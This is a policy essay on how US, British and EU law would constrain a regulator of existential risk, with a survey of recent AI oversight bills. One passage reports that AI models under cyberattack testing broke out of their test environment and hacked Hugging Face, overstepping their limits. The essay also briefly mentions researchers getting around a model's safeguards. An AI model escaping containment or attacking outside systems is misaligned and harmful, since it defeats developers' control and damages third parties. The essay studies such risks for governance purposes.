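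Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a statutory term. Judges also tend to defer to an agency on scientific facts. In 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That case concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would not leak. An agency for existential risk would work at those frontiers nearly all the time, so courts might defer to its risk estimates even where they did not defer to its reading of the statute.

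The right to a jury trial could also limit the agency's power to impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not make a fund manager pay $300,000 for fraud without giving him a jury trial. But fraud is an old common-law claim, and a 1977 ruling still lets the government fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules without a jury. A laboratory that failed to submit a risk assessment would be more like those employers than like the fund manager, but a cautious drafter would still have the agency sue in an ordinary federal court. That would be slow, though it should matter less for licensing than for other enforcement, because refusing a licence is not a fine.

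### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress would also have to decide who could dismiss the agency's leaders. For about ninety years, Congress could bar the president from removing members of a commission except for a cause such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and gave no cause such as neglect of duty.

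On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by six votes to three, that President Trump was entitled to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer to the public for its use only if he can remove those who exercise it for him. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired at will. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the management of nuclear energy first among the tasks that Congress and presidents had chosen to keep at a distance from party politics.

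Roberts held that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues people in federal court. An agency that licensed dangerous projects would do at least some of these things. He contrasted this with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress, and did not decide where the boundary lies. An American version of the New Zealand commissioner, who would study extreme risks and publish reports, might therefore still be legally protected from dismissal. The head of an agency that could halt a project almost certainly would not be.

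The Federal Reserve is the one important exception. On the same day, the Court ruled against the president's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats that ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. But Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration should have let Cook argue her case. Neither reading would help a new agency, which could not trace its history to the national banks of the early republic.

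### The dismissed nuclear commissioner

The president had already applied the same principle to nuclear safety. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose term ran until 2029. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that Hanson was the first commissioner dismissed this way since the NRC began work in 1975. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the email dismissing Hanson gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

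That is a reasonable way to run a ministry, but Congress had deliberately separated the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power. Three weeks earlier, in Executive Order 14300, the president had told the NRC to license reactors faster. Even without an explicit threat, the remaining commissioners could infer that they might be removed too if they resisted.

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned only the FTC. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) argues that the ruling extends to the NRC, and adds that a president can now enforce White House review of draft rules by dismissing anyone who refuses to submit them. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes a more cautious lawyer, Ari Peskoe of Harvard, who notes that the Court did not explicitly end the protection of the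 Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets. In October 2026 the Court also declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board. The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* describes this as signing off on the dismissal, though a refusal to hear a case isn't a ruling on who was right.

The practical effect may be hard to see, because officials who fear dismissal may never resist the president. Jody Freeman, another Harvard professor, told Clark and colleagues that the energy commission resisted the president's attempts to favour coal during his first term, and that she strongly doubted it would do so again. An agency for existential risk would need to resist in the same way whenever a president wanted a weapons laboratory or a friendly company to go ahead.

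Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but doubted whether Congress would have given commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. He warned that a president could now use several agencies together against a business he disliked. This is a strong objection to the one-sentence mandate, because a member of Congress who might trust a board of scientists with the power to stop any technology would have good reason not to trust every future president with it. If Congress later voted to repeal the mandate, the president could veto the repeal, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

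### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways in which Congress might limit presidential influence without protecting anyone from dismissal. It could require a quorum of commissioners or a supermajority vote for any decision. The Senate could refuse to confirm unsuitable nominees. Congress can also require procedures, such as consulting the public before making a rule.

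These devices would protect safety better where projects need a licence than where the agency must intervene to stop them, because a deadlocked agency could neither grant a licence nor order a halt. Suppose an agency has five members and needs four votes to act. If nobody may start a project without a licence, two doubtful members can stop a dangerous one by voting against it. If projects may start freely and the agency has to order a halt, two votes against doing so would let the project continue.

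The protection is still weak. The president could dismiss the two doubters and leave their seats empty. The remaining three members could not then issue a licence until the Senate had confirmed somebody else, but an agency that could issue no licences would soon turn the country's virologists and AI companies against it. Many commissions also have seats for both parties, but according to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether courts will still enforce such rules.

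### Naming the hazards

Congress could avoid many of these disputes by listing the activities the agency controls. For example, it might require a licence to make certain changes to a listed virus, or to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computing power.

| Legal problem | "Prevent existential risk from any technology" | Named hazards with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Clear aim, hardly any boundary | Clear aim and boundary |
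| Major questions | Judges may doubt that Congress meant to allow a halt to AI training | Congress has named the activity |
| Meaning of the statute | Judges decide what counts as an existential risk | Most disputes concern facts, such as which virus or how much computing power |
| Fines | Some offenders may have a right to a jury | The same |
| Dismissal of leaders | The president may dismiss them | The same |

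Naming specific hazards in the law would help with the first three problems but not the last two. It would also limit what the agency could regulate. A developer who found a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power could stay below the threshold. The physicists who cooled 400 kilograms of copper almost to absolute zero would not have needed a licence, because no legislator would have thought to list their experiment.

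American drug law offers a compromise. Since 1984 the Attorney General has been able to restrict a new drug temporarily, before completing the usual procedure, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991) because the statute specified which facts the Attorney General had to consider. An agency for existential risk could likewise publish specific findings and then add a new hazard to its list for, say, two years, after which the restriction would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

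This would give the agency time to examine something unexpected. Courts could still object, since restricting a whole new technology is a bigger step than adding a new drug to a familiar list. "Imminent" would also be the wrong test for a danger that nobody has yet observed, so Congress would have to write a looser one and accept more litigation.

If Congress regulates hazards by name, with one set of rules for viruses and another for AI models, each with its own thresholds, little in the law requires a single agency to administer both. Naming hazards is the safest way to write the statute in the United States, but it weakens the legal case for a broad regulator. A central body could still propose additions to the lists of hazards.

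### Britain and the European Union

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament could enact the one-sentence mandate as it stands. It went nearly that far in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Ministers can use this power only in an actual or threatened emergency, both Houses must approve the regulations within seven days, and the regulations expire after 30 days. Parliament has been willing to grant very wide powers for short periods, but an agency for existential risk would need lasting ones.

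A rejected applicant could still ask a British court to decide whether the agency had stayed within its statute, followed a fair procedure and acted rationally. If the statute itself breached human rights, judges could declare the conflict but would have to leave the law in force. The main weakness of the British arrangement is that each Parliament can repeal the laws of earlier ones. A government with a majority of one in the Commons could abolish the agency in an ordinary bill, whereas an American president's opponents can often block a repeal in the Senate.

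The European Union limits delegation more strictly than either country. The Italian steel company Meroni challenged charges that two Brussels bodies had calculated for the Coal and Steel Community's executive. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the executive could delegate only clearly defined powers whose use it could strictly supervise. It could not delegate wide discretion, because that would let other bodies make policy, a task the treaty had given to the executive.

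The court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. Britain had challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) during a threat to financial stability. The judges upheld the power because the law set detailed conditions and the bans were temporary. An EU agency could therefore probably stop a project that met precise criteria, but could not decide for itself which technologies threatened humanity.

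EU agencies usually avoid the problem by sharing the work. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a new drug, and the European Commission formally authorises it. This works well for medicines because the Commission nearly always follows the scientific advice. It might work less well for an AI model that several governments wanted, because politicians would make the final decision. The EU's aviation safety agency does certify aircraft itself, but it applies detailed technical rules, and nobody has yet written such rules for existential risk.

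### Five bodies for the future

Even an agency with secure legal powers would have to survive changes of government. Legislatures have created several bodies to represent future generations or to warn about distant dangers. None had licensing powers, but they had difficulty showing voters any immediate benefit, as this agency would.

| Body | Strongest power | Resources | Main conflict | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
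| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 | Obtain information and comment on bills, which could delay them | A small office inside parliament | Members of parliament resented its interference | Parliament left the post empty from 2006 and abolished it in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, from 2008 | Investigate complaints, join lawsuits and call for a halt to damage | Its own lawyers and scientists | Opposed particular projects, such as a power plant near the Tokaj vineyards | Became a deputy's post in a general ombudsman's office in 2012 |
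| US Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 | Publish reports for Congress | About 140 staff and $22 million a year at the end | Its reports questioned favoured programmes, including missile defence | Congress ended its funding in 1995 |
| White House pandemic office, under a 2022 law | Advise the president and coordinate departments | Around 20 staff under President Biden | A new president had other priorities | Reportedly almost empty by mid-2025, though the law remained |
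| Wales's commissioner for future generations, from 2016 | Make recommendations that public bodies must answer | About £1.6 million a year | Opposed a new motorway near Newport | Still in office after ten years |

The Israeli commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could examine bills on subjects such as health, education and natural resources, but not defence. He had a right to enough time to prepare an opinion. Although he had no formal veto, a request for time near the end of a parliamentary session could stop a bill from passing. Members of parliament later complained about the office's cost and its influence over their work. Nobody replaced Shoham when his five-year term ended, so members could get rid of the office without voting against future generations.

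Hungary's ombudsman for future generations lost his separate office when the governing party, which had won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, wrote a new constitution and merged four ombudsmen into one. The deputy responsible for future generations can still investigate and advise, but works under the general ombudsman. It is hard to tell whether the ombudsman's opposition to particular projects contributed to the change, because the government also merged offices that had not opposed those projects.

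The American pandemic office had a predecessor, a unit for global health security that President Obama's staff set up in the National Security Council after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2018, less than two years before Covid-19, the Trump administration dissolved the unit and spread its work among others. Congress tried to prevent this from happening again by writing the new office into law. But the president chooses the director, and the law could not make a later president appoint one or pay attention to the advice.

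### Do governments abolish bodies that can obstruct them?

Some people conclude from Israel and Hungary that a body with the power to obstruct will not last, and that an advisory role is safer. The Welsh case seems to support this. The commissioner's strongest power is that public bodies must follow recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, and must publish their responses. The commissioner could not block the motorway but helped make the case against it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, mainly because of its cost and environmental impact.

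But the Office of Technology Assessment only wrote reports, and the White House pandemic office only advised and coordinated. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, another advisory body, closed in 2011 after the government withdrew its money. Advisory bodies are easy to abolish because nothing immediately stops working when they close. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress wanted to show that it would cut its own spending first, and the Office of Technology Assessment was an easy choice because it belonged to Congress and many voters had never heard of it.

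Some of the most obstructive bodies in government, however, have lasted for generations. The Food and Drug Administration keeps medicines off the market for years, and the FAA can ground an airliner. These agencies mostly obstruct private companies, whereas Israel's commission obstructed the members of parliament who could abolish it. The five cases better fit a narrower rule, that a body is in most danger when it obstructs people with that power. The recent pressure on the NRC, which grew when the White House wanted reactors quickly, is consistent with this.

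Five small bodies, chosen partly because they are well known, are not enough to establish such a rule. If it is roughly right, an agency for existential risk would be in a poor position, because it would have to delay government laboratories, military projects and companies that ministers regard as important to national strength. It could reduce the danger to itself by leaving state projects alone, but it would then be ignoring some of the most hazardous work.

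### Do agencies outlive the majorities that create them?

The history of government agencies in general is more encouraging. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman looked at 175 American government organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 per cent, were still there fifty years later. At that rate about seven in ten would survive a century. Repealing a statute takes time and votes, and an established agency has employees, contractors and clients who will defend it. Creating the agency might also make existential risk a normal subject of government, which would make work on it easier for later politicians to support.

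In 2002 David Lewis, another political scientist, found agencies to be much less durable than Kaufman had. Of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 62 per cent had disappeared by the end of that period, and agencies were more vulnerable when their political opponents came to power. If those agencies had existed for an average of 25 years before they disappeared or the study ended, their yearly risk of disappearing was about 2.5 per cent, and at that rate only about one in 12 would last a century. The two studies covered different kinds of organisation and defined disappearance differently, which accounts for some of the gap. Kaufman's organisations were also older and had already survived their early years, so a new agency for existential risk would more closely resemble those Lewis studied.

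An agency can also keep its name and lose most of its ability to act. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment has never been repealed, though the office no longer operates. The NRC is much stronger, but it has lost many of its senior staff, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop. A statute does not always protect an agency from the president. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had given foreign aid since 1961 and had some 10,000 staff. It moved the agency's remaining work, which Kaufman might well have counted as surviving, to the State Department.

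Agencies are safest when powerful people depend on them. Airlines and manufacturers complain about the FAA, but manufacturers need its certificate to sell aircraft, and passengers would be nervous without it. An agency for existential risk could try to build similar support by making its licence valuable, for instance by letting licensed laboratories buy cheaper insurance or work with foreign partners more easily. It could also take on ordinary laboratory accidents, so that it had results to show every year. Both approaches have caused problems for other regulators. Companies that value a licence will want influence over the people who issue it, and Biber's work on competing goals suggests that officials who can show measurable results on accidents may gradually stop working on extinction.

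## Would an agency for AI alone be more workable?

A legislature that has to name the hazards it regulates could begin with one, such as advanced AI. Members of Congress proposed several AI regulators in 2025 and 2026, including a cabinet department. An agency for AI alone would need a narrower range of experts than one for existential risk, and Congress could give it a more precise statute. However, it would still have to understand several hazards, because an AI model might help somebody design a pathogen, attack a power grid or build a nuclear weapon.

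### Scherer's certification agency

Matthew Scherer also outlined an AI regulator in his 2016 article comparing courts with agencies. Congress would create an independent agency with two branches. Policymakers in one would define AI and write the rules for testing it. Specialists in the other would examine applications from developers, who would have to test their systems first and submit the results.

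Certification would be voluntary, and the agency could not ban an uncertified product as the Food and Drug Administration can ban a medicine. A certificate would limit the developer's liability by requiring anyone harmed by the system to prove negligence. If a system was uncertified, victims could claim the full amount from any company that had designed, made or sold it, without proving negligence. For example, if an uncertified system did $100 million of damage and its designer went bankrupt, the victims could collect the whole sum from the seller. This would give sellers a good reason to insist on certified products.

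Certification might work well for ordinary accidents, but it offers little protection against extinction, which would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Even a smaller catastrophe could cause more damage than the developer could pay for. A company worth $50 billion would lose everything whether it caused $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Somebody would need the power to stop a dangerous project, and the later proposals differ mainly over who should have it.

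### Four possible homes

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks, by which they meant help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. They suggested four possible homes for the work:

- a coordinating body of officials from several departments, like the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks;
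- the Commerce Department, which sets technical standards and controls exports;
- the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and nuclear weapons experts;
- a new agency.

The Departments of Commerce and Energy both have a conflict of interest. Commerce exists largely to help American business. Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear energy, and its laboratories build their own AI systems.

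That December the senators chose the Department of Commerce. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created a review office there, headed by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The bill covered both general-purpose models and models designed for fields such as biology, if training them took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A data centre large enough that its owner would have had to report it under the bill could perform that many in under twelve days, running at its full theoretical speed.

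Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The office could then have opened a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days, and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the danger. Officials would have compared what a person could do with the model against what the same person could do without it. That standard is more usable than most of those proposed for existential risk, because testers can measure the difference by giving the same task to people with and without the model, and don't have to estimate the probability of extinction.

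However, the office could require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model that might escape its developer's control could therefore meet the standard, unless the tests also happened to reveal one of those risks. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended.

### Testing without a veto

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed giving the job to the Department of Energy. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require the department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, if asked, hand over the model itself, its code and its training data. Anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

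But the department could not refuse permission. If its testers found that a model could help to make a dangerous virus, they would write a formal report and recommend precautions, but a developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model. The sponsors want to gather evidence before regulating. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing or a new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

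The U.S. Senate bill is unusual in naming existential risk. Its programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity", and would draw up options, possibly including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. The bill's list of adverse incidents also includes a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets. Testers assessing both risks would find unemployment much easier to measure than the risk of human extinction.

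### The FRONTIER Act's under secretary

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would put a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a developer's duties would grow with its size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it. A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the under secretary, to check its precautions continuously.

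A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending tests to move up a tier. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it was training the most dangerous model in the country.

The private verifiers resemble the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, with some improvements. They would have to be independent of the AI industry and could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, a duty the Boeing employees did not have. The developer would still choose its verifier, so a strict one might lose customers.

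The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would treat precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1.18 billion at the Transportation Department's figure of $11.8 million a life. A developer that could plausibly promise $2 billion in benefits would meet the standard. The bill sets no upper limit on the size of the catastrophe, so large enough promised benefits could justify a risk to everyone.

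The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's training, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. A risk would count as catastrophic if it involved at least about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Officials would therefore not need to prove that humanity was in danger, but they would need to show that the risk was present or impending, which could be difficult for a danger that might appear only after months of further training.

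The under secretary would have little legal or financial support. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill establishes the office only through one line in its list of definitions. The bill provides no budget and no special pay for experts, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. Three major sets of rules would be due within 180 days, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about seven years to write its rules for advanced reactors.

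The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers halved the computing power they needed each year, a model with the same abilities would take a quarter as many operations after two years and could fall outside the law.

### Shutdown orders and a Department of AI

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control, and that the department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies and models the law covers. A developer that ignored an order could owe up to $20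 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year.

Homeland Security would not approve anything in advance. A kill switch also works only on copies the developer controls, so it would not stop copies that had been stolen or downloaded after the developer published the model. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

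In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to enforce it (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summary). Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. All advanced AI development would stop until the agency was running and had written its rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit plans before starting and get final approval before release. These requirements are closer to Arvidsson's submission duty than those in any other recent bill.

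Under the FRONTIER Act, a president who disliked regulation could leave the under secretary's post empty, and developers would carry on. But the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would make developers wait until somebody staffed the department. A president who wanted faster development would then have a strong reason to fill the posts quickly, though perhaps with people who would approve almost everything.

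The ban would be hard to apply. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that description, and a developer could reply that they still fail at many things people find easy. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that supports the kill switch bill, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

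| Proposal | Home | When officials could act | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 review office | Commerce | Before release | Prohibit release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | During testing | Block release only if the developer does not take part |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Suspend training, release or internal use, 90 days at a time |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | In certain emergencies | Order a shutdown or limits on use |
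| Sanders-Casar bill | New department | Before development | Refuse approval, ban superintelligence altogether |

### An attack that began before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Roll Call. At least one of the models had not yet been released.

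A licence for release would not have prevented this, because the 2024 bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both define deployment as giving access to people outside the company, which OpenAI had not done. Energy Department testers might have seen the model earlier and recommended stronger barriers. Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, or Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act, could have ordered a halt, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, OpenAI would have had to submit a plan before developing the model, and officials could have asked how the company would contain the tests.

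Congress can learn from the Hugging Face incident, which the company survived. If a model can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it, an agency for existential risk would need authority over training and internal use. The agency would have to inspect companies' private research, which developers are likely to resist more than a check on finished products.

### Oversight without a new agency

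President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order he signed in June 2026, developers may share new models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government and the developers will together choose outside organisations to examine the most capable models for threats to critical infrastructure, as *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* explains. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting, under existing laws, people who use AI to break into computers, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

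Companies already share information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that the Biden administration launched as the AI Safety Institute. No statute establishes the center, so a commerce secretary could close it without Congress's approval. An earlier draft of Trahan and Obernolte's bill would have written the center into law and authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The LessWrong post adds that the draft would have let the center pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The FRONTIER Act dropped these provisions and does not mention the center.

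Commerce has also shown that it can take a model off the market without any AI statute. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another Anthropic model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and the department lifted the controls later that month. Creating an agency would have taken far longer. But a company that could check nationality might have kept selling to Americans, who can misuse a model as easily as foreigners can. Export law also has no standard for when an AI model is safe enough.

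States have assigned the work to offices with quite different jobs. Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act puts its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. An emergency office can receive an urgent report at night, and a financial regulator is used to examining wealthy companies, but neither had much reason to employ machine-learning researchers before these laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as examples of what the clause targets. If Congress blocked state rules and then failed to fund the federal office, developers could face less supervision than before.

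The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, testing models, ordering developers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines. Because the office belongs to the Commission, it avoids the limits on delegation that apply to separate EU agencies, but it also answers to commissioners who want Europe to build a large AI industry of its own. In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a single AI regulator, which would have powers that the AI Security Institute lacks.

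### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support an AI law. If Trump vetoed it, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming everybody voted.

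The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement among members of Congress in early December on which ideas should go into a final law, or on whether it should override state rules. Every pending bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her new version would override only weaker state laws and require audits of AI systems that help to build new models.

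Other proposals are less developed. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would be difficult to make the agency independent now that the president can dismiss the heads of most regulators. Senator Mark Warner would leave model testing to a process led by the government's standards institute.

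Members of Congress also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee that would bring the debates together. Chris Van Hollen, who was running to lead the Senate Democrats, backed a joint committee because AI "covers so many different areas". According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first; Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health and labour, did not endorse the idea; and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense".

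House members also disagree about creating a new committee. Lieu privately pitched a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled it out, but some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer has not said what he thinks of a new committee.

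The dispute affects the choice of agency because committees tend to defend the departments they oversee. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, one for energy and commerce and one for science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new department could involve many more committees, as Homeland Security did. If Congress creates an AI agency without reorganising its own work, the agency's head may spend a lot of time repeating the same testimony to different committees.

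### The case for a separate AI agency

Very few companies can afford to train the largest models, so an AI agency would have few developers to watch. If ten qualified and the agency stationed ten specialists at each, it would need 100 people, about as many as the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. At $500,000 a year each, including pay, equipment and support staff, they would cost $50 million a year, half the yearly sum in the earlier Trahan-Obernolte draft. An agency that also covered virology would need a second inspectorate for many more laboratories.

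The agency could also set its salaries for a single labour market, which the Health and Safety Executive could not do for its nuclear inspectors. It would still compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Low pay is probably not the only obstacle, since the LessWrong post treats the recent departure of two senior figures from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as part of a longer pattern of neglect.

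The best reason for a separate agency may be that it could avoid promoting the AI industry, which Commerce and Energy cannot easily do. The president has described AI as a race with China, and a commerce secretary trying to win that race would be reluctant to suspend the leading American model. The head of a new agency might face the same pressure from the White House, but would not also be responsible for the industry's growth.

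Finally, the law would be easier to defend in court, because it would name the activity it controls.

### Why AI is more than one hazard

The 2024 bill would have required its AI office to employ experts in biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics as well as AI. This requirement was sensible. To find out whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious, a tester needs to know which of its answers are correct, and a machine-learning researcher usually doesn't. The knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons is secret, and much of it is held by the Energy Department's laboratories. An AI agency would therefore need to borrow people from other departments. The bill would have required eight federal bodies to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

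An AI agency might also neglect extinction for the reason Biber gives, which is that it would have so many problems that are more visible. In a legislative framework in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children from AI, stop electricity prices from surging, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship. Crowell & Moring report that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. An AI agency would be under constant pressure to deal with all of these issues, and could show results on them within a year or two. An agency devoted to existential risk would face fewer competing demands, at least in its early years. Congress could protect the AI agency's work on catastrophes by leaving children's safety, electricity and copyright to the departments that already handle them.

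Having few developers to watch also has a disadvantage. Each company would be rich, well connected and important to the stock market, and most of the people able to judge its work would be former employees or might want to work there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found it hard to shut down a single reactor at Davis-Besse. Suspending one of three leading AI developers would be a national event and would probably be harder.

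Opponents of strict rules also argue that a halt in the United States would let China take the lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders answers that the two countries could negotiate limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. An American agency could help by showing that inspectors can check what a developer is training, but it could not make China agree to limits.

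These objections apply at least as strongly to an agency for all existential risks, which would also face several other difficulties. The main exception is the danger of neglect. An office that dealt only with catastrophic risks from AI would avoid most of that danger, and it looks more workable than either a broad regulator or a department responsible for everything to do with AI.

### Adding other hazards later

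Congress could start with an agency for AI and add other hazards to its remit once it had proved effective. A bill that Representative Luz Rivas introduced in June 2026 would start with a wider remit by creating a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a page from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, lists no co-sponsors for the bill.

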